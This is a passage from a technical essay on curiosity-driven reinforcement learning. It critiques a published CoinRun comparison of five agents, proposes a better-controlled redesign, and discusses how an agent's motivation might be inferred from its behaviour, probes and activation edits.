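In the same group's fruit-fly experiment, Kutscher and colleagues found that a different kind of reward, skill discovery (DIAYN), fitted the flies best. The difference in activity between the two sides of one region of a fly's brain correlates with turning speed (0.191), and the sum correlates with forward speed (0.429). The researchers searched the DIAYN network for a pair of components with the same pattern and found correlations of 0.153 and 0.413. The same search in an untrained network gave 0.021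 and 0.113, so the search alone does not explain the result. But a correlation of 0.153 accounts for only about 2% of the variance in turning speed. Also, 3M-Progress was not among the 20 rewards tested on the fly.

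## Checking a published comparison of five agents

Most of the experiments so far measured exploration, attention or representation separately. Shashwat Pandey's *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) compares curious and task-rewarded agents on all three. Pandey concludes that curiosity gives agents broader attention, wider exploration and better-organised representations. The paper's results are consistent with this, but most of the difference comes from comparisons between agents that differed in more than their reward.

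### Five agents in CoinRun

The agents played CoinRun, one of 16 games in a collection called Procgen that generates its levels at random. The player runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava, and the only reward is for reaching a coin at the end of the level. The five agents were:

- DQN (Deep Q-Network), which estimates the value of each action and trains on a replay buffer of past steps, with task reward only
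- PPO, with task reward only
- ICM, with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's bonus
- RND, with the Random Network Distillation bonus
- Transformer-RND, which is PPO with the RND bonus and four transformer layers, which let each part of the image draw on every other part

Each agent trained for one million steps on 10 levels. Pandey made Grad-CAM and LRP maps at five checkpoints, from the untrained network to step 995,000. To study representations, Pandey trained a separate autoencoder on each agent's frames, compressing every frame to 32 numbers. The entropy and clustering scores come from these compressed frames.

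| Measure | DQN | PPO | RND | Transformer-RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map coverage | 28.1% | 31.5% | 33.0% | 35.2% | 37.6% |
| Entropy | 3.73 | 4.01 | 4.38 | 4.67 | 4.91 |
| Silhouette | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 1.46 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The Davies-Bouldin score divides the width of clusters by the distance between them, so lower is better. If two clusters each have an average radius of 1 and their centres are 2 apart, the score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

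All three curious agents scored better than both task-rewarded agents on every measure. Pandey also reports that ICM's heatmaps gradually settled on platform edges and collectibles, while DQN's stayed noisy. PPO and Transformer-RND earned the highest task rewards, and DQN's rewards stayed low. Pandey attributes the results to architecture as well as curiosity, and singles out Transformer-RND for combining wide attention with compact representations.

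Pandey acknowledges that the paper covers only one environment with fixed settings. The paper also reports that DQN scored well on a third clustering measure, Calinski-Harabasz, although its representations looked poor. Pandey concludes that clustering scores need checking against visualizations and behaviour, which also applies to the table above.

### How much of the gap comes from curiosity?

Pandey contrasts ICM with DQN to illustrate how curiosity affects attention. The two agents differ in learning algorithm as well as reward, and the algorithm alone can change an agent's attention a lot.

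Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Atari games, using the same network architecture and no curiosity reward. In Breakout, about 60% of the DQN agents' relevance was on the bricks, compared with about 20% for PPO. DQN also scored lower, but a variant of DQN that scored about as well as PPO had the same focus on the bricks. The size of the replay buffer was part of the cause, since shrinking it reduced DQN's share on the bricks to roughly 25%. The difference also affected behaviour. Changing the bricks' colour made DQN fail almost completely but barely affected PPO.

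PPO and RND are the closest to a matched pair in Pandey's study. We can split the gap between DQN and ICM into three steps and see how much of it lies between PPO and RND. Each number below is an improvement, which for Davies-Bouldin means a decrease.

| Measure | DQN to PPO | PPO to RND | RND to ICM | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map coverage (points) | 3.4 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Entropy | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.18 |
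| Silhouette | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

The difference between PPO and RND is 16% to 31% of the whole gap, depending on the measure. The two task-rewarded agents differ more from each other than PPO and RND do on every measure except entropy, though the margin for silhouette is small enough to come from rounding. The two curious agents, ICM and RND, also differ more from each other than PPO and RND do, on all four measures.

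The last step might show that ICM's kind of curiosity has a stronger effect than RND's, or it could come from differences in the code. *RLeXplore* (2024), a library of curiosity rewards, compares its own versions with earlier ones on 200 Procgen mazes. ICM scored 5.9 in the library's version and 2.5 in the earlier one, and RND scored 5.0 and 1.7. Changing the implementation therefore changed the score by more than three points, while switching between ICM and RND within either set changed it by less than one.

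Even PPO and RND may not be matched. Pandey never names the base algorithm for ICM, and describes only PPO and Transformer-RND as "on-policy", meaning they train on fresh experience. If the plain RND agent used something other than PPO, the two agents also differ in their algorithm. The strength of the bonus is also unclear. As written, the formulas turn a squared prediction error of 4 into a bonus of 0.03 for ICM but 4 for RND, before any rescaling the paper doesn't report.

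In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) compared a better-matched pair of agents on CoinRun, but only by score. They trained PPO with and without RND for 64 million steps, using the same policy architecture, on levels that PPO was known to fail on. Over about nine runs, PPO averaged 0.00 and RND averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.50, where reaching the coin is worth 10. That difference is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. An agent trained with one of their own bonuses averaged 2.55 with a standard deviation of 3.63, so we would have learned very little from a single run of that agent.

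### A million steps on ten levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen and recommended training on 200 levels for 25 million steps at the easy setting, or on 500 levels for 200 million steps at the hard setting. Pandey's agents had at most a twenty-fifth of the recommended steps and a twentieth of the recommended levels.

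Training on too few levels can change what a network learns to detect. *Understanding RL Vision* describes CoinRun agents trained on different numbers of levels. Two researchers judged how many of each network's features were interpretable, for example because they consistently responded to the same kind of object. The average over two networks and both researchers was 20% with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. The researchers call these ratings subjective and mainly illustrative. The networks trained on 100 levels finished nearly all of those levels but only about 63% of new ones. One of them used irrelevant background objects, apparently to estimate its distance from the end of a memorised level.

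An agent trained on ten levels might therefore have a broad attention map because it uses the scenery to recognise where it is. But Pandey's agents trained for only a million steps, so they may not have had time to memorise much, and undertraining could be the bigger problem. Beylier and colleagues found that most changes in attention happened early, before scores improved noticeably. Agents that learn at different speeds could have different maps at one million steps and similar ones later. The table gives one coverage figure per agent and doesn't name the checkpoint, so it can't show whether this happened.

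### Is broad attention supposed to be good?

Pandey describes DQN's attention as "narrower" in the introduction but as diffuse and broad in the results. A map can be both if it highlights a small total area scattered across the screen, but then "breadth" needs separate measures for area and scatter. For ICM, Pandey counts broad attention as an effect of curiosity and the increasing precision of the maps as a sign of good learning. The maps can't test the hypothesis if both broader and more focused ones count as support for it.

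The paper proposes two new metrics that might have settled this: attention diversity, for the breadth of a map, and attention change rate, for how much it shifts over time. It calls both effective in its conclusion but gives no formula or value for either. "Coverage" is also ambiguous. The paper introduces the table's measure as Grad-CAM coverage, but its discussion refers to exploration coverage and ranks Transformer-RND first. ICM has the highest coverage in the table, so the discussion either uses a measure that the table omits or contradicts the table.

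Grad-CAM is also a coarse way to measure a 1.5-point difference in coverage. If the agents used the common Atari network, the last convolutional layer would divide a 64 × 64 image into a 4 × 4 grid. Each cell would cover 6.25% of the image, about four times the gap between PPO and RND. An average over many frames can still detect a smaller difference, but that average would depend heavily on the threshold for counting a pixel as covered, which Pandey does not give.

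### The autoencoder never sees the policy

The other three measures in the table have a more basic problem. Pandey interprets them as evidence about the agents' internal representations, but the autoencoders trained only on the frames the agents saw and didn't use the policy networks' activations.

Suppose we recorded every button the ICM agent pressed and replayed the presses on the same levels without a network. Cobbe and colleagues note that Procgen games are deterministic, so the replay would produce exactly the same frames. An autoencoder trained on those frames with the same random seed would give the same entropy, silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores, even though there would be no policy network representations to measure.

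These scores may still reflect differences in exploration. RND's frames are effectively spread over 21 groups and PPO's over 16 if the entropies are in bits, or 80 and 55 if they are in nats. Both pairs of numbers depend on how Pandey divided the compressed frames into groups, which the paper does not explain. Each agent also had its own autoencoder, so a difference in scores may partly reflect chance differences in how the autoencoders trained.

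The blurry reconstructions of DQN's frames have the same problem. They show only that one autoencoder reconstructed one set of frames badly, but Pandey takes them as a sign that DQN's representations are underdeveloped. If DQN did see a narrow range of scenes, we might have expected those frames to be easier to compress.

The measures are also not independent of one another. Across the five agents, the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores have a correlation of −0.99, and both come from the same autoencoders as the entropy. A random ranking of five agents would put a given three in the top three places one time in ten. The agreement between measures adds little further evidence against chance, because three of the four largely repeat the same information.

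Pandey calls the trends "consistent and reproducible" but does not report how many seeds each agent had or how much the results varied between seeds. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, a reply or the study's code. The study is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about curiosity but provides very little evidence for them.

### A redesign

The redesign tests only whether adding a novelty bonus makes a policy network respond to more kinds of object. It uses four agents with the same algorithm, network and number of tuning trials.

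| Agent | Bonus | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | Baseline |
| PPO with RND | RND | Tests the claim |
| PPO with ICM | ICM | Shows whether another curiosity reward has the same effect |
| PPO with a borrowed bonus | A sequence of bonuses recorded from an RND agent | Shows whether any extra reward has the same effect |

The borrowed bonus has the same size and decline over training as a real one, but is unrelated to what the agent is currently seeing. Every agent gets a second value output for the bonus, and the baseline's is trained on an RND return that never affects its actions. An untrained network and a random player serve as further controls. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) similarly compares PPO, ICM and RND with an agent that acts at random and one that does nothing. This comparison doesn't need DQN. For transformers, the useful comparison is between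 one trained with RND and one trained without it.

The agents train on 200 easy CoinRun levels for 25 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen so that ordinary agents could learn it without exploration bonuses, which should make it easier to compare agents with equal scores. But the curiosity bonus may make little difference on these levels. The experiment would be worth repeating on the hard levels that Pecháč and colleagues used, where the bonus should matter more but differences in skill will be harder to remove.

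The number of seeds depends on how much the results vary. A standard formula, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning on language models, gives the number of seeds per agent as

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference we want to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If silhouette scores vary by 0.05 between seeds, detecting Pandey's 0.05 gap between PPO and RND takes 16 seeds per agent. If map coverage varies by 3 points, detecting the 1.5-point gap takes 63.

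We don't know how much results vary between seeds, so a pilot with five seeds per agent should come first. Its estimate will still be rough. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty on two of the eight tasks because the first three runs happened to agree. Twenty seeds per agent is a sensible starting plan. At the three GPU-hours per run that Cobbe and colleagues report for PPO, 80 runs would take 240 GPU-hours, or ten days on one GPU, plus the time needed for the curiosity networks.

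The shared test set should use 200 levels that no agent trained on, with four frames per level, one each from a PPO agent, an RND agent, an ICM agent and a random player, for 800 frames in total. The three trained agents should come from extra training runs, so that none of the networks being compared is tested on its own frames. The measurements should then be repeated on each agent's own frames.

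The main measure is the effective number of object kinds:

1. Label the player, coin, enemies, saws, lava, boxes, platforms and background in every frame.
2. Blur one kind at a time and record how much the action probabilities change.
3. Average each kind's effect over the frames that contain it, and divide by the total so that the shares sum to 1.
4. Calculate the effective number of kinds, 2^H, from the entropy H of the shares.

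The researcher should repeat this at every checkpoint, comparing the agents once at equal numbers of steps and once at equal scores. Changing the background's colour and measuring the drop in score would show whether an agent with a higher number relies on the background.

Exploration and representation need their own measures. Position coverage and visitation entropy measure exploration and can be computed directly from the game's coordinates. For representation, linear probes can test how well the policy network's last hidden layer predicts the distance to the coin and to the nearest enemy, with the probes trained and tested on separate levels. CKA can then show whether PPO and RND networks differ more from each other than two PPO networks with different seeds do.

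Before training, the researcher should also choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as half an object kind. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5, then with 20 seeds per agent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between RND and PPO would extend about 0.32 on either side of the estimate. If RND's average is 0.05 higher than PPO's, the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.37. This excludes 0.5, so the result would count against the claim in CoinRun, provided it holds at equal steps and at equal scores. An interval from −0.2 to 0.9 would be inconclusive because it includes both 0 and 0.5.

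If the borrowed bonus broadens attention as much as RND does, the cause is probably the extra reward and not novelty. If RND's attention is broader only on frames it collected itself, the bonus has probably changed where the agent goes rather than how it perceives what it sees.

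## Inferring an agent's motivation from its internals

Saying that an agent has become curious could mean at least five things. Many people would say it if a well-controlled experiment found that a novelty bonus makes a policy network respond to more kinds of object, but that result would not establish most of the five.

### Five claims about a curious agent

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
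| Researchers trained the agent with a curiosity reward | The training code or a log of the rewards |
| The agent tends to go to novel places | Its visits, compared with those of a random agent and a task agent |
| A probe can read novelty from the agent's activations | Accuracy beyond what position and elapsed time allow |
| The agent's choices depend on that information | A predicted change in behaviour when a researcher edits the information |
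| The agent pursues novelty as a goal | Novelty-seeking in situations unlike training, by whatever route is available |

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. An agent whose curiosity bonus faded during training may no longer explore and instead walk straight to the exit. An agent may explore by following walls without encoding which rooms are new. A network may encode how often the agent has visited a room because this helps estimate how much time is left, without using that information to choose where to go.

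The training code settles only the first claim. Without the code, we may not be able to infer the reward from behaviour, because very different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

### Two rewards, one policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that we can add a certain kind of reward without changing which policies are optimal. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set it to zero for states that end the episode. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

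F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode the extra rewards cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount.

Suppose an environment has a hall, a doorway and an exit, with γ = 0.9. The task reward is 1 for leaving through the exit. The doorway has a potential of 1, and the hall and the exit each have a potential of 0.

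| Move | Task reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to doorway | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Doorway back to hall | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Doorway to exit | 1 | −1 | 0 |

We can't tell by watching an agent walk to the exit whether it trained on the task reward or the total. Under both rewards, the direct route from the hall is worth 0.9 (0 + 0.9 × 1 for the task, 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 for the total), and leaving from the doorway is better than turning back by 0.19. These values are the same even though the total looks like a reward for discovery, since it gives 0.9 for reaching the doorway and nothing for leaving.

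Without the penalty for going back, an agent trained on the total reward could walk back and forth, collecting 0.9 on every second step. That is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so it would never leave. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make the best policy worse at the task unless we know more about the environment.

Ordinary curiosity bonuses have no such charge. They also depend on the agent's history, so adding one to the task reward generally produces a reward that depends on more than states and actions (*BAMDP Shaping*, 2024). *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts any curiosity reward into potential form and proves that the optimal policies for the task stay the same. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends this to a family of methods. According to *A Unified Framework for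 Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, the original version uses the curiosity return that the agent can expect from each point onward as the potential. In sparse gridworlds, agents with unconverted bonuses settled on policies that were worse at the task. An agent with a converted bonus could train on novelty and still end up with the policy that task reward alone would favour.

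Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora (2011) compared a learner that receives the extra reward with one that doesn't, but whose starting value estimates are raised by each state's potential. The two make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of action rules they also behave alike. In the example, if value estimates normally start at zero, the second learner would value both actions in the doorway at 1 before it had found the exit. Its starting estimates would make it seem as drawn to the doorway as the first learner, even though it receives no bonus.

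### How much behaviour can reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited observation of an agent could reveal about its reward, depending on how the agent chooses actions.

If the agent always acts optimally, and sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, we can rule out only rewards that would make a different set of actions optimal. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the same actions optimal.

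An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10, the agent in the doorway leaves with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.9), or 87%. Doubling all the rewards would raise this to 98%, so anyone who knew β could detect the change. But the task reward and the total in the table both give 87%, because potential shaping leaves the advantages unchanged, so even the agent's mistakes don't reveal it.

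A second ambiguity arises because, when an action has several possible results, the policy depends only on the average reward. Suppose a lift opens onto a gallery or a cellar with equal probability. Whether the agent gets a reward of 1 only for the gallery or only for the cellar, the average is 0.5 per ride. If the odds change to 90–10 in favour of the gallery, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, and the two rewards may favour different actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different results. They suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

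These best-case results assume unlimited data and an agent that, for some reward, is either optimal or errs in the assumed way. A frozen network in an unfamiliar level may not be close to optimal for any reward. Changing the environment is still useful, but it provides evidence about the network rather than a measurement of its training reward.

### Can one frame show that a place is new?

There is a simple argument that many agents' networks can't compute novelty, so their activations may not be a more direct source of evidence.

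Once its weights are frozen, a policy network without memory is a fixed function of its current observation. If the agent sees the same frame on its first visit to a room and on its hundredth, the activations and action probabilities are identical, so the network can't track the number of visits. Giving the network the last four frames only extends its view back by three steps.

During training, the curiosity module holds the visit counts or predictor networks. If the policy doesn't receive the module's output as an input, novelty can affect the policy only through weight updates. After an action has led to a high bonus, training makes that action more probable in similar frames. Training keeps revising this tendency, but by the time the policy has learned to enter a new room, the room may no longer be new.

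Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, describe the same situation as a problem for learning, because the policy can't observe the counts or module weights that determine the reward. They compare this to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps when the agent has no clock. When they gave the policy the counts, or a summary of them, exploration improved for several kinds of bonus, as we would expect from the argument. This result doesn't show, however, that networks without the counts encode no trace of novelty.

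The argument has exceptions. The frame may show traces of the past, such as an open door or a missing key. The weights also store some information about training, so a network may respond unusually to images unlike those it trained on. It could even learn to encode the error an RND predictor had at the moment of freezing, since that error is a function of the frame. But after freezing, this signal would not fade as the agent revisited the same frame.

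A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step, so it can track what it has seen during an attempt. The argument doesn't apply to the *Never Give Up* agent because it has such a memory and also receives its previous curiosity reward as an input.

### Memory in agents that learned to explore

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tests the argument fairly well, although it had a different purpose. Agents trained on three Procgen games received a reward for reaching frames unlike earlier frames in the same attempt. Only some of the agents had a recurrent memory.

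In Maze, where the screen doesn't show where the agent has been, memory was vital at every number of training levels. Agents with memory reached over 90% of the exploration score of a hand-written wall-following rule. In Miner, memory made no clear difference with 200 training levels, possibly because the player digs through dirt, so the screen shows where it has been. But memory did help in Miner with more than 500 levels, while in Jumper it helped with 200 levels but helped less with more levels. The argument about what a single frame can reveal therefore seems right, but it isn't enough to predict exactly when an agent needs memory to explore well.

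Memory can also produce exploration without any curiosity reward. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a transformer on task reward alone. Its input included its recent actions, observations and rewards. The task stayed the same for about 30 attempts on average before changing, so information from early attempts was useful in later ones. The table shows the transformer's score at different memory lengths, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect.

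| Memory (tokens) | Choosing among three slot machines | Crossing a frozen lake with holes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | not tested |

The scores also fell to around zero when the task usually changed after every attempt. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge from task reward if the agent has memory and the task recurs. Their evidence is somewhat indirect, because they measured exploration mainly through reward. They also filled the network's memory with the results of random actions before each test, which may have supplied some of the information the agent needed. Still, an agent can explore, or even keep track of what it doesn't know, without having had a curiosity reward.

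*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) shows why the information a probe finds in an agent's internals isn't enough to explain the agent's choices. It trains one policy to explore and another to use what the first has found. The two policies share a transformer and differ only in its last layer. Given the same history, a probe on the shared layers would find the same information for both, although only one acts to gather more.

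### Agents that ran past the coin

Two older experiments show what it takes to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Neither used a curiosity reward, but the same problem arises with agents trained on one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents without memory on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough to fix it.

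Counting coins alone would have hidden the failure, because an agent running right often hits a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a remedy, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental hits by measuring how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin.

They then tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was present. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have mispredicted its behaviour.

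In another test, the agent earned reward by opening chests that each needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, but when they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including keys it had no use for. Exploration could become a substitute goal in the same way if finding new rooms usually led to reward. Conversely, an agent rewarded for novelty in Super Mario Bros. may only have learned to go right, because new territory usually lies in that direction.

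Langosco and colleagues also tested a way to decide whether a path is directed at a goal. In a small gridworld, they compared the path's probability if the agent were heading for some square with its probability under a fixed rule with no goal. When a policy headed to the goal's old location, its path was millions of times more probable under the first explanation. The second explanation fitted better for a policy that got stuck when it started in a new place. To test for a novelty goal, we could add "the least-visited square" to the list of possible destinations. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and the result depends on which goals are on the list.

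### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco's networks, a 15-layer policy trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was also more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for path length.

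About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers looked through these and found 11 that were active at the cheese's position. To test whether the policy used them, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most probable action at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels affect the action mainly through the cheese's position, though they also carry something else, since the action sometimes changed even when the position didn't.

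Next, they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647, and it rose to 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step had the average probability, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour 1.3% of the time with the single edit and 2.6% with the 11-channel edit. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

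The edits were also less symmetrical than a control for "wanting cheese" would be. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the edit may have changed what the network detected rather than how strongly the policy favoured it. A novelty edit would raise the same question.

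### Probing and steering robot policies

More recent work applies these methods to much larger networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) picked out neurons whose output was associated with words such as "fast" or "slow". Over ten simulated tasks, activating the "fast" neurons led to movements 27.73% larger, on average, than activating the "slow" ones. On a physical robot, they compared such edits with activating random neurons and with adding the word to the instruction. A novelty experiment also needs the random comparison, because almost any large edit will change behaviour.

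Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe to estimate how far a robot had got through its task, labelling each moment of a successful run with the fraction of time remaining. A failure-detection method that used the probe gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on real tasks. Visit counts also rise with time, so a probe meant to detect novelty could easily be tracking time too, rather than novelty.

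In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to change a robot's behaviour. For each of 15 simulated tasks, they trained linear classifiers to tell the activations of successful runs from those of failed runs. Pushing the activations along the classifiers' directions while the robot worked raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the direction means "success". Lei and colleagues note that a direction can predict the outcome without causing it. They also chose by trial whether to push towards or away from the direction. That is reasonable when the aim is a better robot, but a researcher testing what the direction means has to choose which way to push beforehand, because otherwise an improvement either way would count as support.

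### Six tests for a trained agent

The following tests start with behaviour and end with an intervention on the network. An agent trained on task reward, an untrained network and a random player should go through the same tests.

1. Freeze the weights and remove the bonus. If the policy takes the curiosity reward as an input, replace it with a typical constant value. Then measure the agent's coverage in each attempt. This excludes the explanation that exploration depends on continuing updates, with the module making each visited place less attractive in turn. If coverage collapses, the curiosity was in the training process more than in the policy.

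2. Place the agent in new levels, including some where the unexplored area lies in an unusual direction. This excludes a memorised route and simple rules such as "go right". Zisselman's agents did well on the first part. After training on 200 mazes, their exploration score was only 1.7% lower in unseen mazes, while the score of agents trained on task reward fell by 38.8%. (The task agents had no memory, but adding one made them worse.) Success here still doesn't show that the agent responds to novelty, because following walls also works in new mazes.

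3. Make a familiar object rare and a new one common. For example, let the agent pass ten red boxes and one blue box, then offer it one of each at a fork. Repeat with the colours swapped. This excludes a fixed preference for how an object looks. Such preferences are common. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Suppose a curious agent chooses red 80% of the time when red is rare and 70% when it is common. Only the 10-point difference is due to rarity, and the rest is a preference for red. A policy without memory should show no difference at all unless the boxes remain in view.

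4. Add a noise source. Put a panel of random static in one room, a panel with a learnable pattern in another, and a recording that repeats the same short burst of static in a third, all equally bright and equally fast. This separates attraction to flicker or unpredictability from a tendency to seek things that can be learned. An agent drawn to flicker should treat all three alike, and one drawn to unpredictability should stay with the fresh static. The result says little about whether the agent had a curiosity reward, since several such rewards favour known noise over useful evidence, as Viteri and colleagues proved with their alarm example.

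5. Probe for visit count or prediction error while controlling for position and time. First predict the quantity from the agent's position and the time step, then see how much the activations add. If position and time give an R² of 0.70 and adding the activations raises it to 0.73 on new levels, the activations account for a tenth of the remaining variance. This excludes a map or a clock as the source of the probe's success. A stricter version compares visits to the same square at the same time step after different histories. For a policy without memory, identical frames must give identical activations, so a positive result there means that the frames differ or that the analysis has an error.

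6. Edit the probed direction and predict the change in behaviour. If the probe's weights are w, adding δw/‖w‖² to the activations raises its prediction by δ. With w = (3, 4) and δ = 1, the edit adds (0.12, 0.16), and 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. The researcher should state in advance that making a familiar room read as new will make the agent more likely to enter it, and that the reverse edit will make it less likely. This excludes the explanation that the network encodes novelty but doesn't use it. Random edits of the same size show whether any disturbance would do, and checking that the agent still avoids lava shows whether the edit has simply broken the policy.

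For the last test, copying activations from a real visit, as Mini and colleagues did, may be better than adding an artificial vector because it keeps the activations close to values the network normally produces. The researcher could replace the activations on a tenth visit with those from a first visit to the same square, and compare the effect with a swap between two tenth visits. In a recurrent network, the researcher also has to decide whether to edit the activations at one step or the memory itself, because the unedited memory may restore the original information on the next step.

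All of these tests are needed to support the claim about a goal. An agent might pass the first two by following walls, or pass the last one in a single maze because the direction controls left turns there. A convincing result would be an edit that is found in one set of levels and, in another set, redirects the agent towards different places by different routes.

### Is "motivation" the right word?

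Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that a trained agent pursues its reward. Reward changes the network's weights during training, but the resulting behaviour need not be aimed at reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would take the reward and skip the pizza. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

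We can apply this definition to curiosity by letting an agent choose between a familiar place where the curiosity module still gives a bonus and a new place where it gives none. An agent that stays at a noisy TV may prefer the bonus to discovery, or it may only have learned to approach screens. A frozen policy without memory would stay even if we deleted the module, so its choice doesn't show which explanation is right. The *Never Give Up* agent receives its reward as an input, so we could test it better by feeding in high values in a familiar room and seeing whether it stays.

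Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. The commentator gwern objects that reward is the optimization target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute. Another objection is that any kind of training might produce a network that itself learns from reward as it acts. Rentschler and Roberts's transformer comes close, since it takes its past rewards as input and uses them to choose its next action.

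Both sides may be right about different agents. The object-pushing agent of Haber and colleagues chooses actions based on the prediction errors it expects, so saying that it pursues prediction error describes how it chooses. For a feedforward PPO agent with an RND bonus, the same statement describes how it was trained, and whether it also describes the policy is an open question.

Philosophers have a version of this problem for people and animals. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described two opposing demands on the idea of reward. It should be simple enough to work as an innate learning signal, but also be something the agent tries to achieve. A curiosity bonus clearly meets the first demand. This section starts with five claims partly to avoid defining the bonus as something the agent tries to achieve.

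Talking about motivation can still be useful in practice. We can predict the maze agent's path in many different mazes by assuming it is heading for the place marked by the edited activation. A list of its responses to individual frames would be far less useful. But the word "motivation" suggests a single, stable aim. In CoinRun the actor and critic had different aims, and the maze agent switched between two depending on the layout. Calling an agent motivated by novelty seems justified if its behaviour follows rarity across new levels and an edit can redirect it as predicted. Until then, "trained with a novelty bonus" or "tends to visit new places" is more accurate.
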